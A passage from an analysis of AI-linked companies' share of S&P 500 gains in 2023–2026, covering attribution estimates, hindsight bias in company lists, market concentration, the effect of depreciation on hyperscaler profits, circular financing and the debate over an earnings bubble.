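|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.2 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 18% |
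| Alphabet | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9% |
| Apple | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5% |
| Meta | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Amazon | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Tesla | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3% |
| All seven | 13.6 | 7.5 | 23.0 | 48% |
| All other companies | 11.5 | 10.3 | 24.4 | 52% |
| Index, with dividends | 25.0 | 17.9 | 47.4 | 100% |

Nvidia and Alphabet together contributed more than the other five. Amazon, the biggest spender on property and equipment, added only 0.2 points in 2025.

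Without the seven companies, the S&P 500 would have returned 9.94% in 2023, instead of 26.29%, and 11.75% in 2024, according to シルバーブラット (2025) in *S&P 500 月例レポート*, the Japanese edition of S&P Dow Jones Indices' monthly report. The index provider's *U.S. Equities Market Attributes December 2025* puts the 2025 return without them at 10.4%. The seven therefore produced 62% of the return in 2023, 53% in 2024 and 42% in 2025. First Trust gives similar shares for 2024 and 2025, at 53.7% and 42.5%.

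The index provider attributes 55% of the 2023–2025 gain to AI-linked companies. Extending the two-year formula to three years and applying it to the provider's yearly figures gives 52%, so the formula's 48% for 2024–2025 may also be a few points too low.

These "without" figures subtract the seven companies' contributions. The group made up about 28% of the index at the start of 2024, so the other companies' 11.75 points came from the remaining 72%, a return of about 16%. They returned about 16% again in 2025. An investor who owned only those other companies would have earned about 34% over the two years, compared with 47% for the whole index. By this measure, the Magnificent Seven raised the index's return by about 13 points, or a little over a quarter of it.

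### Estimates with longer lists

In the most quoted estimate, published for J.P. Morgan in September 2025, Cembalest credited AI-related stocks with 75% of the S&P 500's returns since November 2022, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its growth in capital spending. According to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*, shares in the 29 direct AI companies on his list had risen 181%, while the index without any AI-linked companies had risen 25%.

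Cembalest (2026), in *Smothering Heights*, updated the figures to 22 December 2025 with a list of 42 companies:

| Since November 2022 | 28 direct AI companies | 8 utilities | 6 equipment makers | All 42 | Rest of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price return | 195% | 66% | 174% | 190% | 26% |
| Share of index's price return | 76% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 78% | 22% |
| Share of earnings growth | 63% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 66% | 34% |
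| Share of growth in capital spending and R&D | 70% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 71% | 29% |

Cembalest sums up these results as 65–75%, slightly below his 78% figure for returns. The spending share is well below the 90% reported in September, probably because it now includes research and development, which drug makers and many other companies also fund. *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026) gives a range of 65–80% for the same 42 companies.

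The share of the gain that came from a list of companies is hard to interpret without knowing the list's starting weight in the index. If 42 companies rose 190%, the others rose 26%, and the 42 produced 78% of the gain, they must have made up about a third of the index in November 2022. They would therefore have produced about a third of the gain even with average returns.

Cembalest also points out that without these 42 companies the S&P 500 would have lagged Europe (33%), Japan (59%) and China (50%). But this comparison removes the best performers from the American index and not from the others. The European index, for example, still includes ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips.

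In February 2026 Goldman Sachs launched a version of the S&P 500 that excludes AI companies. Axios' *Goldman Sachs launches AI-free index* (2026) reports that the excluded companies made up about 45% of the index. Over the previous three years the S&P 500 had risen 76%, and the version without AI 32%. Goldman's note doesn't state AI's share of the gain, but these figures imply one:

1. An index that started at 100 ended at 176. AI companies were 45% of that, or 79, and the others 97.
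2. The others had grown by 32%, so they started at about 73, and the AI companies at about 27.
3. The AI companies gained about 52 of the index's 76 points, or 69%.

This assumes that the same companies stayed in the index throughout. It is still a useful check because Goldman drew up its list separately from J.P. Morgan and reached a share only nine percentage points lower.

CaixaBank Research attributes 60% of the rise in the index's market value since ChatGPT's launch to the Magnificent Seven. In late 2024, J.P. Morgan put their share of returns since the start of 2023 at 70%, according to The Irish Times' *AI bubble* (2024). That looks too high. The index provider's yearly figures give only 57% for 2023 and 2024 together, so the bank must have used a different method. For 2025 alone, the fund manager Sequoia, quoted in Kiplinger's *How the Stock Market Performed*, attributes about 60%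 of returns to AI- and tech-related companies.

| Estimate | Companies counted | Period | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| シルバーブラット | Magnificent Seven | 2024 | 53% |
| S&P Dow Jones Indices | Magnificent Seven | 2025 | 42% |
| S&P Dow Jones Indices | Magnificent Seven | 2023–2025 | 55% |
| CaixaBank Research | Magnificent Seven | From November 2022, published May 2026 | 60% of market value gain |
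| RBC Wealth Management | Nvidia and six others | 2024 | 55% |
| Sequoia, in Kiplinger | AI- and tech-related companies | 2025 | 60% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Axios | Companies it calls "AI enablers" | Three years to February 2026 | 69% (implied) |
| Moneycontrol, on J.P. Morgan | About 40 AI-related companies | November 2022 to September 2025 | 75% |
| Cembalest | 42 AI-related companies | November 2022 to December 2025 | 78% |

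None of the listed sources gives an estimate for a broad group of AI-linked companies over exactly 2024–2025. Over similar periods, broad groups accounted for a share of the index gain 14 to 23 percentage points higher than the Magnificent Seven alone. Adding that margin to the seven companies' 48% gives 62–71%.

### Apple, Tesla, Amazon and the power companies

Apple is the hardest company to classify, and its size makes the classification important. It spent about $9 billion on property and equipment in its 2024 fiscal year, while Alphabet spent $53 billion. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scores companies' use of AI from 1 to 5 based on their annual reports. Every member of the Magnificent Seven except Apple has scored 5 since 2023. The paper describes Apple as widely seen to lag behind its peers.

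Apple was the second-largest contributor to the index's return in 2024, according to Voronoi, though its share price rose only about 30%. It started the year as 7% of the index, so that rise added 2.2 percentage points, more than Meta added by rising 66%.

Cembalest attributes Apple's whole gain to AI, which is hard to defend. Apple's shares rose 7% the day after it announced its AI features in June 2024, so investors were paying for AI to some extent. But that was less than a quarter of the shares' rise that year, and investors lost some of their enthusiasm when Apple delayed several of the features.

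Tesla earns most of its revenue from cars and sells little AI today, but its share price depends heavily on hopes for self-driving taxis and robots, which are AI products. Investors therefore have more reason to see Tesla as an AI company than to see Apple as one.

Amazon's contribution includes its retail business as well as its cloud division, which earned about 58% of the company's operating profit in 2024. Counting only 58% of Amazon's contribution lowers the two-year total by about 0.8 points, but this still overstates AI's part because the division also sells ordinary cloud services.

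The next table shows how much these choices matter for 2024–2025. Broadcom, which designs AI chips for Google and others, is outside the Magnificent Seven but contributed about 2.8 points over the two years.

| Companies counted | Points of the 47.4% return | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven | 23.0 | 48% |
| Without Apple | 20.3 | 43% |
| Without Apple and Tesla | 19.0 | 40% |
| Without Apple, Tesla and Amazon's shops | 18.2 | 38% |
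| The same, plus Broadcom | 21.0 | 44% |

Power companies are just as hard to classify. Cembalest's eight utilities include Southern, which sells electricity to millions of homes, and Constellation, a nuclear operator that has signed supply deals with data centre owners. But the eight together produced only 0.8% of the index's gain, so including or excluding them hardly changes the result.

Similar industrial companies can be classified as AI-linked or as alternatives to AI. Cembalest counts Trane and Johnson Controls as AI companies because they make cooling equipment. Ehsan (2026), in *The Anti-AI ETF Is Here*, describes a fund marketed as a refuge from AI and software, whose largest holdings make engines, trucks and air conditioners. He thinks its biggest holding may already be profiting from the AI boom. Data centres need backup generators as well as cooling, so a portfolio of such companies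 may fall along with Nvidia if data-centre construction stops.

### Hindsight selection

A list of AI companies drawn up after a market rise tends to include the companies that rose. Suppose an index has 100 companies of equal size. Over a year, 50 of them, chosen by chance, rise 40% and the others stay flat, so the index gains 20%. An analyst who names 20 "AI companies" beforehand will on average pick ten winners, which contribute 4 points, or 20% of the gain. If the analyst instead waits until the end of the year and finds an AI connection for 16 winners and four others, the list contributes 6.4 points, or 32% of the gain, solely because it was drawn up later.

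The share depends on which companies are counted. In *U.S. equity returns in 2025*, a review for RBC, Bogdanova (2026) reports that seven stocks produced just over half of the S&P 500's gain that year: Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Broadcom, JPMorgan Chase, Palantir and Meta. They were the index's largest contributors in 2025, and she describes them all as having "at least some exposure to the AI theme". EconoFact then presents them as "seven AI-oriented stocks", although JPMorgan Chase is a bank. The Magnificent Seven, a list that existed before 2025, produced 42% of the same gain.

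First Trust found that replacing Tesla with Broadcom raises the group's share for 2025 from 42.5% to 47.9%. Broadcom had overtaken Tesla in market value by the end of that year, but an analyst choosing the seven largest technology companies in January 2024 would have picked Tesla.

A Bank of America strategist popularised the name "Magnificent Seven" in 2023, after the group had already risen strongly that year. Hindsight therefore biases any calculation for the group that starts in November 2022, but has much less effect on one that starts in January 2024. The 48% share for 2024–2025 is thus one of the cleaner estimates, though it counts Apple in full and leaves out Broadcom.

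A more serious problem with Cembalest's list is that at least eight of its 42 companies were not in the index in November 2022, when he starts measuring. These include Palantir, Uber, Dell and GE Vernova, which was not yet a separate company. But the list also contains disappointments such as Adobe and Intel, so he did not simply collect winners.

How high would the share be with a list from 2022? A rough test is to remove the companies that few analysts would then have called AI companies:

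- Broadcom gained about $1.4 trillion in market value from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, or 5% of the whole index's $26.3 trillion gain.
- Palantir, Oracle and Micron together gained about $1 trillion, or 4%.
- The utilities and equipment makers produced 2% of the price return, according to Cembalest.

Removing them lowers his 78% to about 67%. This probably overstates the effect of hindsight, because it removes only companies that did well, and some analysts in 2022 would have included Micron, whose memory chips go into AI servers. This result and the RBC and Broadcom cases suggest that hindsight adds 5 to 11 percentage points. If so, a broad list chosen without hindsight would have accounted for between 50% and 65% of the index's return in 2024–2025.

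Yu and colleagues offer a more systematic way to build such a list, because they scored each year's annual reports separately from 2016 to 2025. A score of 4 or 5 means that a company used AI in production or had built it deeply into its business. In 2022, 5% of S&P 500 companies scored 4 or 5, so a list based on that year's scores would include about 25 companies. By 2025 the share was 21%, which would put about 105 companies on the list.

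Their method has two weaknesses for this purpose. The scores come from a recent language model, GPT-5-mini, which may have learned from its training data which companies later became AI leaders. The scores also measure how much a company uses AI, so a maker of data centre transformers could score 1 while earning large profits from the boom.

Choosing companies purely by size avoids any judgment about AI. In 2024 an index of the S&P 500's ten largest companies rose 41%, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. Those companies made up about 32% of the S&P 500 at the start of the year, so they contributed roughly 13 points, or just over half of its return. That is about the same as the Magnificent Seven's 53%. Most of the companies are on both lists, so this calculation cannot separate gains due to AI from gains due to other things that favoured very large companies, such as steady profits and the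 popularity of index funds.

Smaller companies did much worse. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every member equally rose 13% in 2024, about half as much as the ordinary index.

### Concentration

These uneven gains have left the index dependent on a few companies. The usual measure of this concentration is the ten largest companies' share of the index's market value.

| Date | Ten largest companies' share of market value |
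|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | About 40% |
| Mid-1990s | 17% |
| Dot-com boom, around 2000 | About 28% |
| 2015 | 17% |
| Mid-2025 | Almost 40% |
| May 2026 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 38% |

The dot-com figure comes from Chase's *The 'Magnificent Seven' effect* (2026), which puts the July 2026 share about 10 points above the share in the dot-com era. According to Edwards and Didio's *In the Shadows of Giants*, the index was more concentrated in mid-2025 than at any time since the mid-1960s. That period includes the early 1970s, when investors crowded into about fifty popular growth companies known as the Nifty Fifty.

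Another measure is the share of companies that beat the index. In First Trust's data, only 27% did so in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 30.5% in 2025. The closest earlier figures are 29% in 1998 and 31% in 1999, and the share jumped to 63% in 2000, when technology shares collapsed. By this measure the recent market has been about as narrow as the dot-com boom, though the top ten companies' share of the index's value is much higher now. Lichtenberg reports that a Goldman economist considers today's market less narrow and less concentrated than in 1999–2000, so the ranking seems to depend on the measure.

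The rise in 2026 has been even more concentrated. By mid-May, technology companies had produced 85% of the index's 10% return for the year, according to Goldman strategists quoted by Lichtenberg. Nvidia, which makes up 9% of the index, had produced a fifth of the return.

Concentration makes the index more sensitive to bad news about a few companies. If the ten largest fell 30% and the rest did not move, the index would lose about 12% with the top ten at 41% of its value, but about 5% with them at 17%, their share in 2015. A fall in AI shares would probably hit all the largest companies together, because they sell to one another and depend on the same spending.

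It is less clear whether concentration means that shares are overpriced. In November 2024 the European Central Bank warned that dependence on a few very large companies raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble. J.P. Morgan said in its outlook for 2025 that there was no bubble, but called the valuation gap between the ten largest companies and the rest "unsustainable". The top ten traded at 29 times expected earnings, and the others at 19 times.

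Comparing the largest companies' share of value with their share of profits gives a better indication than concentration alone. If ten companies make 41% of the profits and hold 41% of the value, investors pay the same price for each dollar of their profit as for anyone else's. The relative price is

(top ten's share of value ÷ their share of profits) ÷ (others' share of value ÷ others' share of profits)

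In May 2026 the ten largest companies made up 41% of the index's value and 34% of its profits, so investors paid about 35% more for a dollar of their profit than for a dollar of the others' ((41 ÷ 34) ÷ (59 ÷ 66) = 1.35). In the mid-1990s the ten largest had about 17% of both value and profits, a ratio of about 1. J.P. Morgan's figures for late 2024, which use expected earnings, give 29 ÷ 19 = 1.53, so the premium may have shrunk since then even as concentration increased.

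Most of the rise in concentration since the mid-1990s matches a rise in the top ten companies' share of profits. If the top ten had traded at the same price per dollar of profit as the rest of the index, they would have made up 34% of it in May 2026 instead of 41%. That 34% is still twice the top ten's share in the mid-1990s. The other 7 points reflect the higher price investors paid per dollar of the top ten's profits, which could be a mistake or a fair price for faster growth.

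Other countries' markets also show that high concentration can last. The American top-ten share is about 40%, and Cembalest finds that only Japan and India have less concentrated markets. Small countries often have one or two dominant companies, so they are not close comparisons for an economy as large and varied as the American one. Edwards and Didio studied the last time ten companies had such a large share, and they describe the link between concentration and later returns as nuanced.

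## How AI spending becomes profit, and how much of the market's rise that explains

A company's shares can rise because it earns more or because investors pay more for each dollar it earns. Its contribution to the index's gain combines both effects. Nvidia and Broadcom, the two largest suppliers, produced about 24% of the S&P 500's gain in market value between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. With four hyperscalers included, the figure is about 48%. If only the part that came from higher earnings is counted, these percentages fall to about 18% and 37%.

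### Earnings, valuation and dividends

A share's price is its yearly earnings per share times its price-earnings ratio (P/E). With dividends added, a return therefore has three parts:

total return = (1 + earnings growth) × (1 + change in P/E) − 1 + dividends ÷ starting price

Suppose a company earns $5 a share and trades at 20 times earnings, or $100. A year later it earns $5.50 a share, trades at 21 times earnings, or $115.50, and has paid a dividend of $1.50. The total return is 17%. Earnings growth accounts for 10 percentage points, the higher P/E for 5 and the dividend for 1.5. The last half point comes from investors paying the higher ratio on the extra earnings.

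Silverblatt gives the figures needed to apply this to the S&P 500. He uses operating earnings, which leave out one-off items, and part of the 2025 figure is an estimate.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | +9.3% | +12.8% | +23.3% |
| P/E | +12.8% (22.3 to 25.2) | +3.2% (25.2 to 26.0) | +16.4% |
| Price return | 23.3% | 16.4% | 43.5% |
| Dividends, in points | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
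| Total return | 25.0% | 17.9% | 47.4% |

If the P/E had stayed at 22.3, the index would have risen 23.3% over the two years, a little over half of its actual rise. Higher valuations contributed more to the rise than earnings growth in 2024, and much less in 2025.

Silverblatt's table of ratios lists a P/E of 29.33 for 2024, which divides the price at the end of 2025 by 2024 earnings. Comparing it with the 22.34 for 2023 could mislead a reader into thinking that the ratio rose 31% in 2024.

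Other analysts use other measures of earnings and get somewhat different splits:

| Points of return from earnings growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Silverblatt's operating earnings | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| First Trust | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| Pandit | about 13 | about 13 |
| Carson Group, expected earnings | – | 12.2 |
| Kiplinger, also citing Carson | – | 14.3 |

First Trust attributes 10.6 percentage points of the S&P 500's rise in 2024 to a higher P/E, but only 2.5 points in 2025. Pandit's *The S&P 500’s Rally Isn’t Running on Fumes*, written for J.P. Morgan's asset management arm, attributes 55% of the 2024 price gain and 79% of the 2025 gain to earnings, up from 27% in 2023. But it also reports that the index's P/E on expected earnings rose only from 22.1 to 22.2 in 2025, which would mean that earnings account for nearly all of that year's gain.

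The investment firm Carson Group published two breakdowns of the 2025 return. *A Strong Year Driven by Profits* uses the earnings that analysts expect for the next twelve months. The version in Kiplinger divides the 14.3 points from earnings into 5.5 from higher sales and 8.8 from wider profit margins. All of these sources attribute at least two-thirds of the 2025 return to earnings. For 2024, estimates of earnings' share of the price gain range from about 40% to 55%.

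### Suppliers and hyperscalers as groups

The next table applies the same split to the two largest suppliers and four hyperscalers. The values for Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet come from Stock Analysis' pages *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026), *Broadcom Inc. (AVGO)* (2026) and *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)* (2026). Microsoft's value at the end of 2025 comes from the accounting firm EY (2026).

| | Value, end 2023 ($ trillion) | Value, end 2025 ($ trillion) | Change in value | Earnings, 2023 | Earnings, 2025 | Change in earnings | Change in P/E |
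|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.22 | 4.53 | +271% | $9.2bn a quarter | $31.9bn a quarter | +245% | +7% |
| Broadcom | 0.52 | 1.64 | +214% | $3.39 a share | $4.91 a share | +45% | +117% |
| Alphabet | 1.75 | 3.78 | +116% | $73.8bn | $132.2bn | +79% | +21% |
| Microsoft | 2.79 | 3.59 | +29% | $82.5bn | $119.3bn | +45% | −11% |
| Amazon | 1.57 | 2.47 | +57% | $30.4bn | $77.7bn | +156% | −39% |
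| Meta | 0.91 | 1.66 | +83% | $39.1bn | $60.5bn | +55% | +18% |
| Four hyperscalers | 7.02 | 11.50 | +64% | $225.8bn | $389.7bn | +73% | −5% |

Nvidia's profit figures are for the three months to October, the latest results investors had at each year's end. Quarterly profit roughly doubled in 2024, to $19.3 billion, while the shares rose about 170% (Fortune, 2025). By the end of that year, investors were therefore paying about 29% more per dollar of profit. In 2025 profit grew faster than the share price, which reversed most of that 29% rise.

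Broadcom is the hard case among suppliers because its market value tripled while its earnings per share rose only 45%, according to the company data page *Broadcom Inc*. Part of the gap comes from accounting. Broadcom bought the software company VMware in late 2023 and now charges part of the purchase price against profit every year. But free cash flow per share, which that charge does not reduce, rose even less, by 34%. Most of Broadcom's gain reflects AI chips that investors expected it to sell later.

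The hyperscalers' combined earnings grew faster than their market value, so their P/E fell from about 31 to 30. These earnings include some one-off items. In 2025, a tax charge lowered Meta's profit by about $16 billion, and a gain on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI raised its profit by about $8 billion.

The share of returns that comes from earnings also depends on the start date. Pandit measures from November 2022, when technology shares were cheap after that year's fall, and finds that earnings supplied only 64% of the Magnificent Seven's return. Alphabet's results vary even within the period. Its earnings per share rose 39% in 2024, more than its share price, but Trefis found that a higher P/E was the largest single source of its 79% gain from February 2025 to March 2026.

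### One purchase of $100 billion

Hyperscalers' spending raises suppliers' profit at once but reduces the hyperscalers' own profit gradually, because depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life as a yearly charge. The illustrative example below assumes that the supplier keeps half of the price as profit, slightly less than Nvidia's 55% profit margin in the quarter to October 2024, and that the servers last six years.

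1. A hyperscaler pays $100 billion for servers. It has swapped cash for equipment of the same value, so the purchase itself does not lower its profit.
2. The supplier records $100 billion of sales, subtracts $50 billion of costs and reports a profit of $50 billion in the same year.
3. The hyperscaler charges one-sixth of the price, $16.7 billion, against its profit in each of the next six years, starting with the first.

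| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's profit | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| Hyperscaler's depreciation | −16.7 | −16.7 | −100 |
| Combined profit | +33.3 | −16.7 | −50 |

An investor who owns both companies sees their combined profits rise by $33.3 billion in the first year, before counting any revenue from the servers. Without that revenue, the two would lose $50 billion over six years, the cost of making the servers. Together they make money only if customers pay more than $50 billion for the computing, after electricity and other running costs. The hyperscaler alone needs $16.7 billion a year after those costs to break even.

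If the hyperscaler had to charge the full price immediately, combined profit in the first year would be a loss of $50 billion instead of a gain of $33.3 billion. Spreading the cost therefore improves that year by $83.3 billion, and in general:

boost to combined profit = this year's spending − this year's depreciation

### When spending grows, levels off or stops

The next table extends the example to several years of purchases. Spending reaches $250 billion in the third year and then follows one of three paths. The numbers are again illustrative and leave out whatever the servers earn.

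| Year | Spending grows about 60% a year | Combined profit | Spending levels off | Combined profit | Spending stops | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +33 | 100 | +33 | 100 | +33 |
| 2 | 160 | +37 | 160 | +37 | 160 | +37 |
| 3 | 250 | +40 | 250 | +40 | 250 | +40 |
| 4 | 400 | +48 | 250 | −2 | 0 | −85 |
| 5 | 640 | +62 | 250 | −43 | 0 | −85 |
| 6 | 1,000 | +75 | 250 | −85 | 0 | −85 |

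In the fourth year of the middle path, the supplier still earns $125 billion, as much as the year before, but combined profit falls by $42 billion because the hyperscaler now records depreciation on four years of servers instead of three. By the eighth year, the combined loss settles at $125 billion a year. Depreciation then equals spending, so the boost is zero. It would also be zero if the companies were spending ten times as much, because the boost depends on how fast spending grows, not on its level.

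If spending stops, the supplier loses all of these sales at once, while the hyperscaler keeps recording depreciation on its old servers until the eighth year.

If spending grows at a steady rate, combined profit stays above zero only if that rate is more than 41% a year. The five largest companies increased their spending by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reported in November 2026 that analysts expected growth of 93% for 2026 and 44% for 2027. The real threshold is lower, because companies spread the cost of buildings over far more than six years. The servers also bring in revenue, so combined profit could stay positive even if spending grows more slowly. But unless that revenue rises quickly, profit growth will slow when spending growth does.

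In September 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated the effects of hyperscalers cutting their capital spending back to the 2022 level, a case it considered extreme. Invezz reports that this would remove about 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth then projected for S&P 500 companies in 2026. The index's P/E could also fall by 15–20%, according to Fortune (2025). In the identity above, for example, a 10% drop in earnings and a 15% drop in the P/E would lower share prices by 23.5%.

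### How long a chip lasts

The size of the early boost depends on the buyer's estimate of useful life, and companies disagree about it. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

| Assumed life of the servers | Yearly charge on $100 billion | Combined profit in year 1 | Growth in spending needed to keep combined profit positive |
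|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | +$16.7 billion | 173% a year |
| 4 years | $25 billion | +$25 billion | 84% a year |
| 5 years | $20 billion | +$30 billion | 55% a year |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | +$33.3 billion | 41% a year |

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that hyperscalers assume their chips will stay useful for too long, which makes their current profits look too high. Nvidia brings out faster chips about once a year, and a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity earns more by running the newest ones. Defenders of the longer lives reply that companies move old chips to easier work, such as answering simple queries, and can still rent them out. Both sides can be right, since a six-year-old chip may still work but earn very little. Carpinelli and colleagues count short replacement cycles among the medium-term risks of the boom.

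The total depreciation charge is the same whatever useful life a company assumes, so a longer life only moves profit from later years to earlier ones. The shift can still be large. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $720 billion from 2023 to 2025, not counting most finance leases. If servers and networking gear made up 65% of that, as they recently did at Alphabet, they cost about $470 billion. Spread over six years, the charge is $78 billion a year, and over three years it is $156 billion. The shorter life would have cut the four companies' 2025 profit by at most $78 billion before tax, compared with the $390 billion they earned after tax. The actual cut would be smaller, because the companies would already have fully depreciated servers bought before 2023. Useful lives therefore affect the level of hyperscalers' profits, but they can't explain most of the growth since 2023.

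### Suppliers and cloud companies that fund their customers

Critics call it circular financing when cloud companies and suppliers invest in the labs that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and, after costs, perhaps $4 billion of profit. If the lab later sells new shares at three times the old price, the stake is worth $30 billion and the cloud company can report the $20 billion increase as a gain. Its reported profit then totals $24 billion, even if the lab has no paying customers yet.

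Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this arrangement inflated the value of the labs, because the investor profits when its customer spends more. His main example is Amazon, which invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon classed the stake as a "Level 3" asset, meaning it estimated the value with its own models rather than taking it from a market price.

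The $60.6 billion figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because outside investors were also paying cash for Anthropic shares at rising prices, and the shares have traded on a stock exchange since November 2026. Not every stake raises profit, either. Microsoft has had to record its share of OpenAI's losses, which lowered its earnings in most quarters.

Money that tech companies invested in AI labs and got back as revenue also paid for only a small part of the equipment bought in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic total $21 billion, some of it from before 2024. The four largest hyperscalers spent about $660 billion in those two years, so the labs' $21 billion could have funded about 3% of that. Later plans were much larger. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in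 OpenAI in stages, though it put in far less in early 2026.

Gains on stakes in other companies have a bigger effect on reported profit, especially in 2026. The company data page *Alphabet Inc* shows earnings of $10.95 a share for 2025 and $19.45 for the latest twelve months, while free cash flow fell from $6.07 to $1.63 a share. Profit rose from a third of revenue in 2025 to half in the latest twelve months, a higher margin than advertising and cloud services normally earn. Much of the jump probably comes from gains on investments such as Alphabet's stake in Anthropic.

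### Estimates for the 2024–2025 rise

The market value of the S&P 500 rose by $18.4 trillion over the two years. The narrow estimate of AI spending's part in this counts the gains of the two main suppliers, and the wide estimate adds the four hyperscalers. The last two columns repeat both with only the gains due to earnings, meaning how much each company's value would have risen at its end-2023 P/E:

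gain due to earnings = value at the end of 2023 × earnings growth

For Nvidia, this is $1.22 trillion × 245%, or $3.0 trillion. The table uses the actual gain where the formula gives a larger figure, as it does for Microsoft and Amazon.

| | Gain in value ($ trillion) | Share of index gain | Gain due to earnings ($ trillion) | Share of index gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.31 | 18% | 3.00 | 16% |
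| Broadcom | 1.12 | 6% | 0.23 | 1% |
| **Narrow: suppliers** | **4.43** | **24%** | **3.23** | **18%** |
| Alphabet | 2.03 | 11% | 1.38 | 8% |
| Amazon | 0.90 | 5% | 0.90 | 5% |
| Microsoft | 0.80 | 4% | 0.80 | 4% |
| Meta | 0.75 | 4% | 0.50 | 3% |
| **Wide: suppliers and hyperscalers** | **8.91** | **48%** | **6.81** | **37%** |

The companies' contributions to the index return give almost the same percentages, 24% and 46%. The wide figure is a little lower because the index leaves out stock that founders hold and rarely trade, such as much of Meta's.

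The narrow estimate assumes that everything the two suppliers gained came from data centres. That is nearly true of Nvidia, which earned $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion of revenue from them in the quarter to April 2026, according to Morningstar's *3 years of the AI stock market boom in charts*. It is much less true of Broadcom, where Morningstar's forecasts imply that AI accelerators brought in about $6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, roughly a third of sales. But the estimate leaves out smaller suppliers such as Micron, AMD and the makers of power equipment.

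Judging by Morningstar's own calculation, adding these would not change the result much. The US market gained 85.6% in the three years from May 2023. Semiconductor companies accounted for 22.8 percentage points of that, or 27% of the gain, and Nvidia alone for 12.2 points. That period includes a sharp rise in other chip makers' shares in 2026, so semiconductor companies probably accounted for between 24% and 27% of the 2024–2025 gain.

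The wide estimate attributes all of the hyperscalers' gains to AI, which is clearly too much. Throughout the period, Alphabet and Meta made most of their profits from advertising, and Amazon and Microsoft made much of theirs from ordinary cloud services, online shops and office software. AI capital spending also reduces these companies' profits through depreciation, and they earn it back only when customers pay for AI services or when AI improves their advertising. The wide estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit for these six companies.

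The earnings-only estimates assume that AI spending did not raise any company's P/E. For Broadcom that is almost certainly wrong, because investors raised its P/E in expectation of orders from data centre owners. But the method also increases the estimate for Nvidia, because it values each company's new profits at that company's own starting P/E. At the end of 2023 Nvidia's P/E was about 33, based on its latest quarterly profit times four, compared with 22 for the index. At the index's P/E, Nvidia's extra $91 billion of yearly profit would be worth $2.0 trillion instead of $3.0 trillion, or 11% of the index's gain instead of 16%.

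These figures add up share gains, so they don't measure how much lower the index would have been without the spending. If hyperscalers had not built data centres, Nvidia would certainly be worth much less. But Microsoft and Meta might have used the money to buy back their own shares, which would have supported their prices. Companies outside AI might have gained from lower interest rates but sold less to households whose shares had risen less. An estimate of the causal effect would have to account for all of these changes.

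Suppliers' share gains are the part of the market's rise most directly tied to AI spending, because the suppliers' extra profits come largely from the hyperscalers' purchases. Counting only those gains, AI capital spending explains about a fifth to a quarter of the 2024–2025 rise. Including the hyperscalers' gains could bring the figure closer to half, but only if investors valued those companies more highly because of what they were building.

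### The argument about an earnings bubble

In a valuation bubble, investors pay too much for each dollar of profit, and the P/E is unusually high. In an earnings bubble, the P/E can look normal because profits are temporarily high. In Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (July 2026), Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang judge a pure valuation bubble less likely than in the late 1990s, because profits have risen along with prices. But they see a growing risk of an earnings bubble, because the investment boom itself creates a large part of those profits.

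Wilson and Chang think investors may be right about profits for the next two or three years but wrong about what follows, especially for companies that supply the AI boom. Competition and further innovation could also reduce margins. They doubt that AI profits can easily justify the $27 trillion that AI-related companies have gained in value since late 2022.

Goldman's chief global equity strategist, Peter Oppenheimer, has moved in the same direction. In Axios' *Goldman Sachs says we're not in an AI bubble (yet)* (2025), he attributed the rise in prices to strong profits rather than speculation and said the biggest risk was disappointing earnings. By August 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (2026), he was writing that there "may be an earnings bubble" in technology.

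Peter Berezin of BCA Research had made the same case for months. He argues that earnings bubbles are harder to spot because analysts usually cut their profit forecasts only after the shares have fallen. On 14 July 2026 IBM lost 25% of its value after its revenue was 3.7% below forecasts, and two banks cut their estimates only afterwards. This supports his point about analysts, but it is weak evidence about AI suppliers, whose results were beating forecasts at the time.

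Another Goldman strategist, who covers US shares, argues that the earnings are real in *Earnings, not valuations, are fuelling the US stock market* (Financial Times, June 2026). Earnings per share in the index grew 18% in the first quarter, and 14% at the median company outside the largest technology firms. Earnings forecasts rose faster than share prices, so the P/E on expected earnings fell from 22 to 21. A basket of chip, power and other suppliers gained 33% while analysts raised its expected earnings by 30%. In the late 1990s, by contrast, investors bid up prices for profits far in the future.

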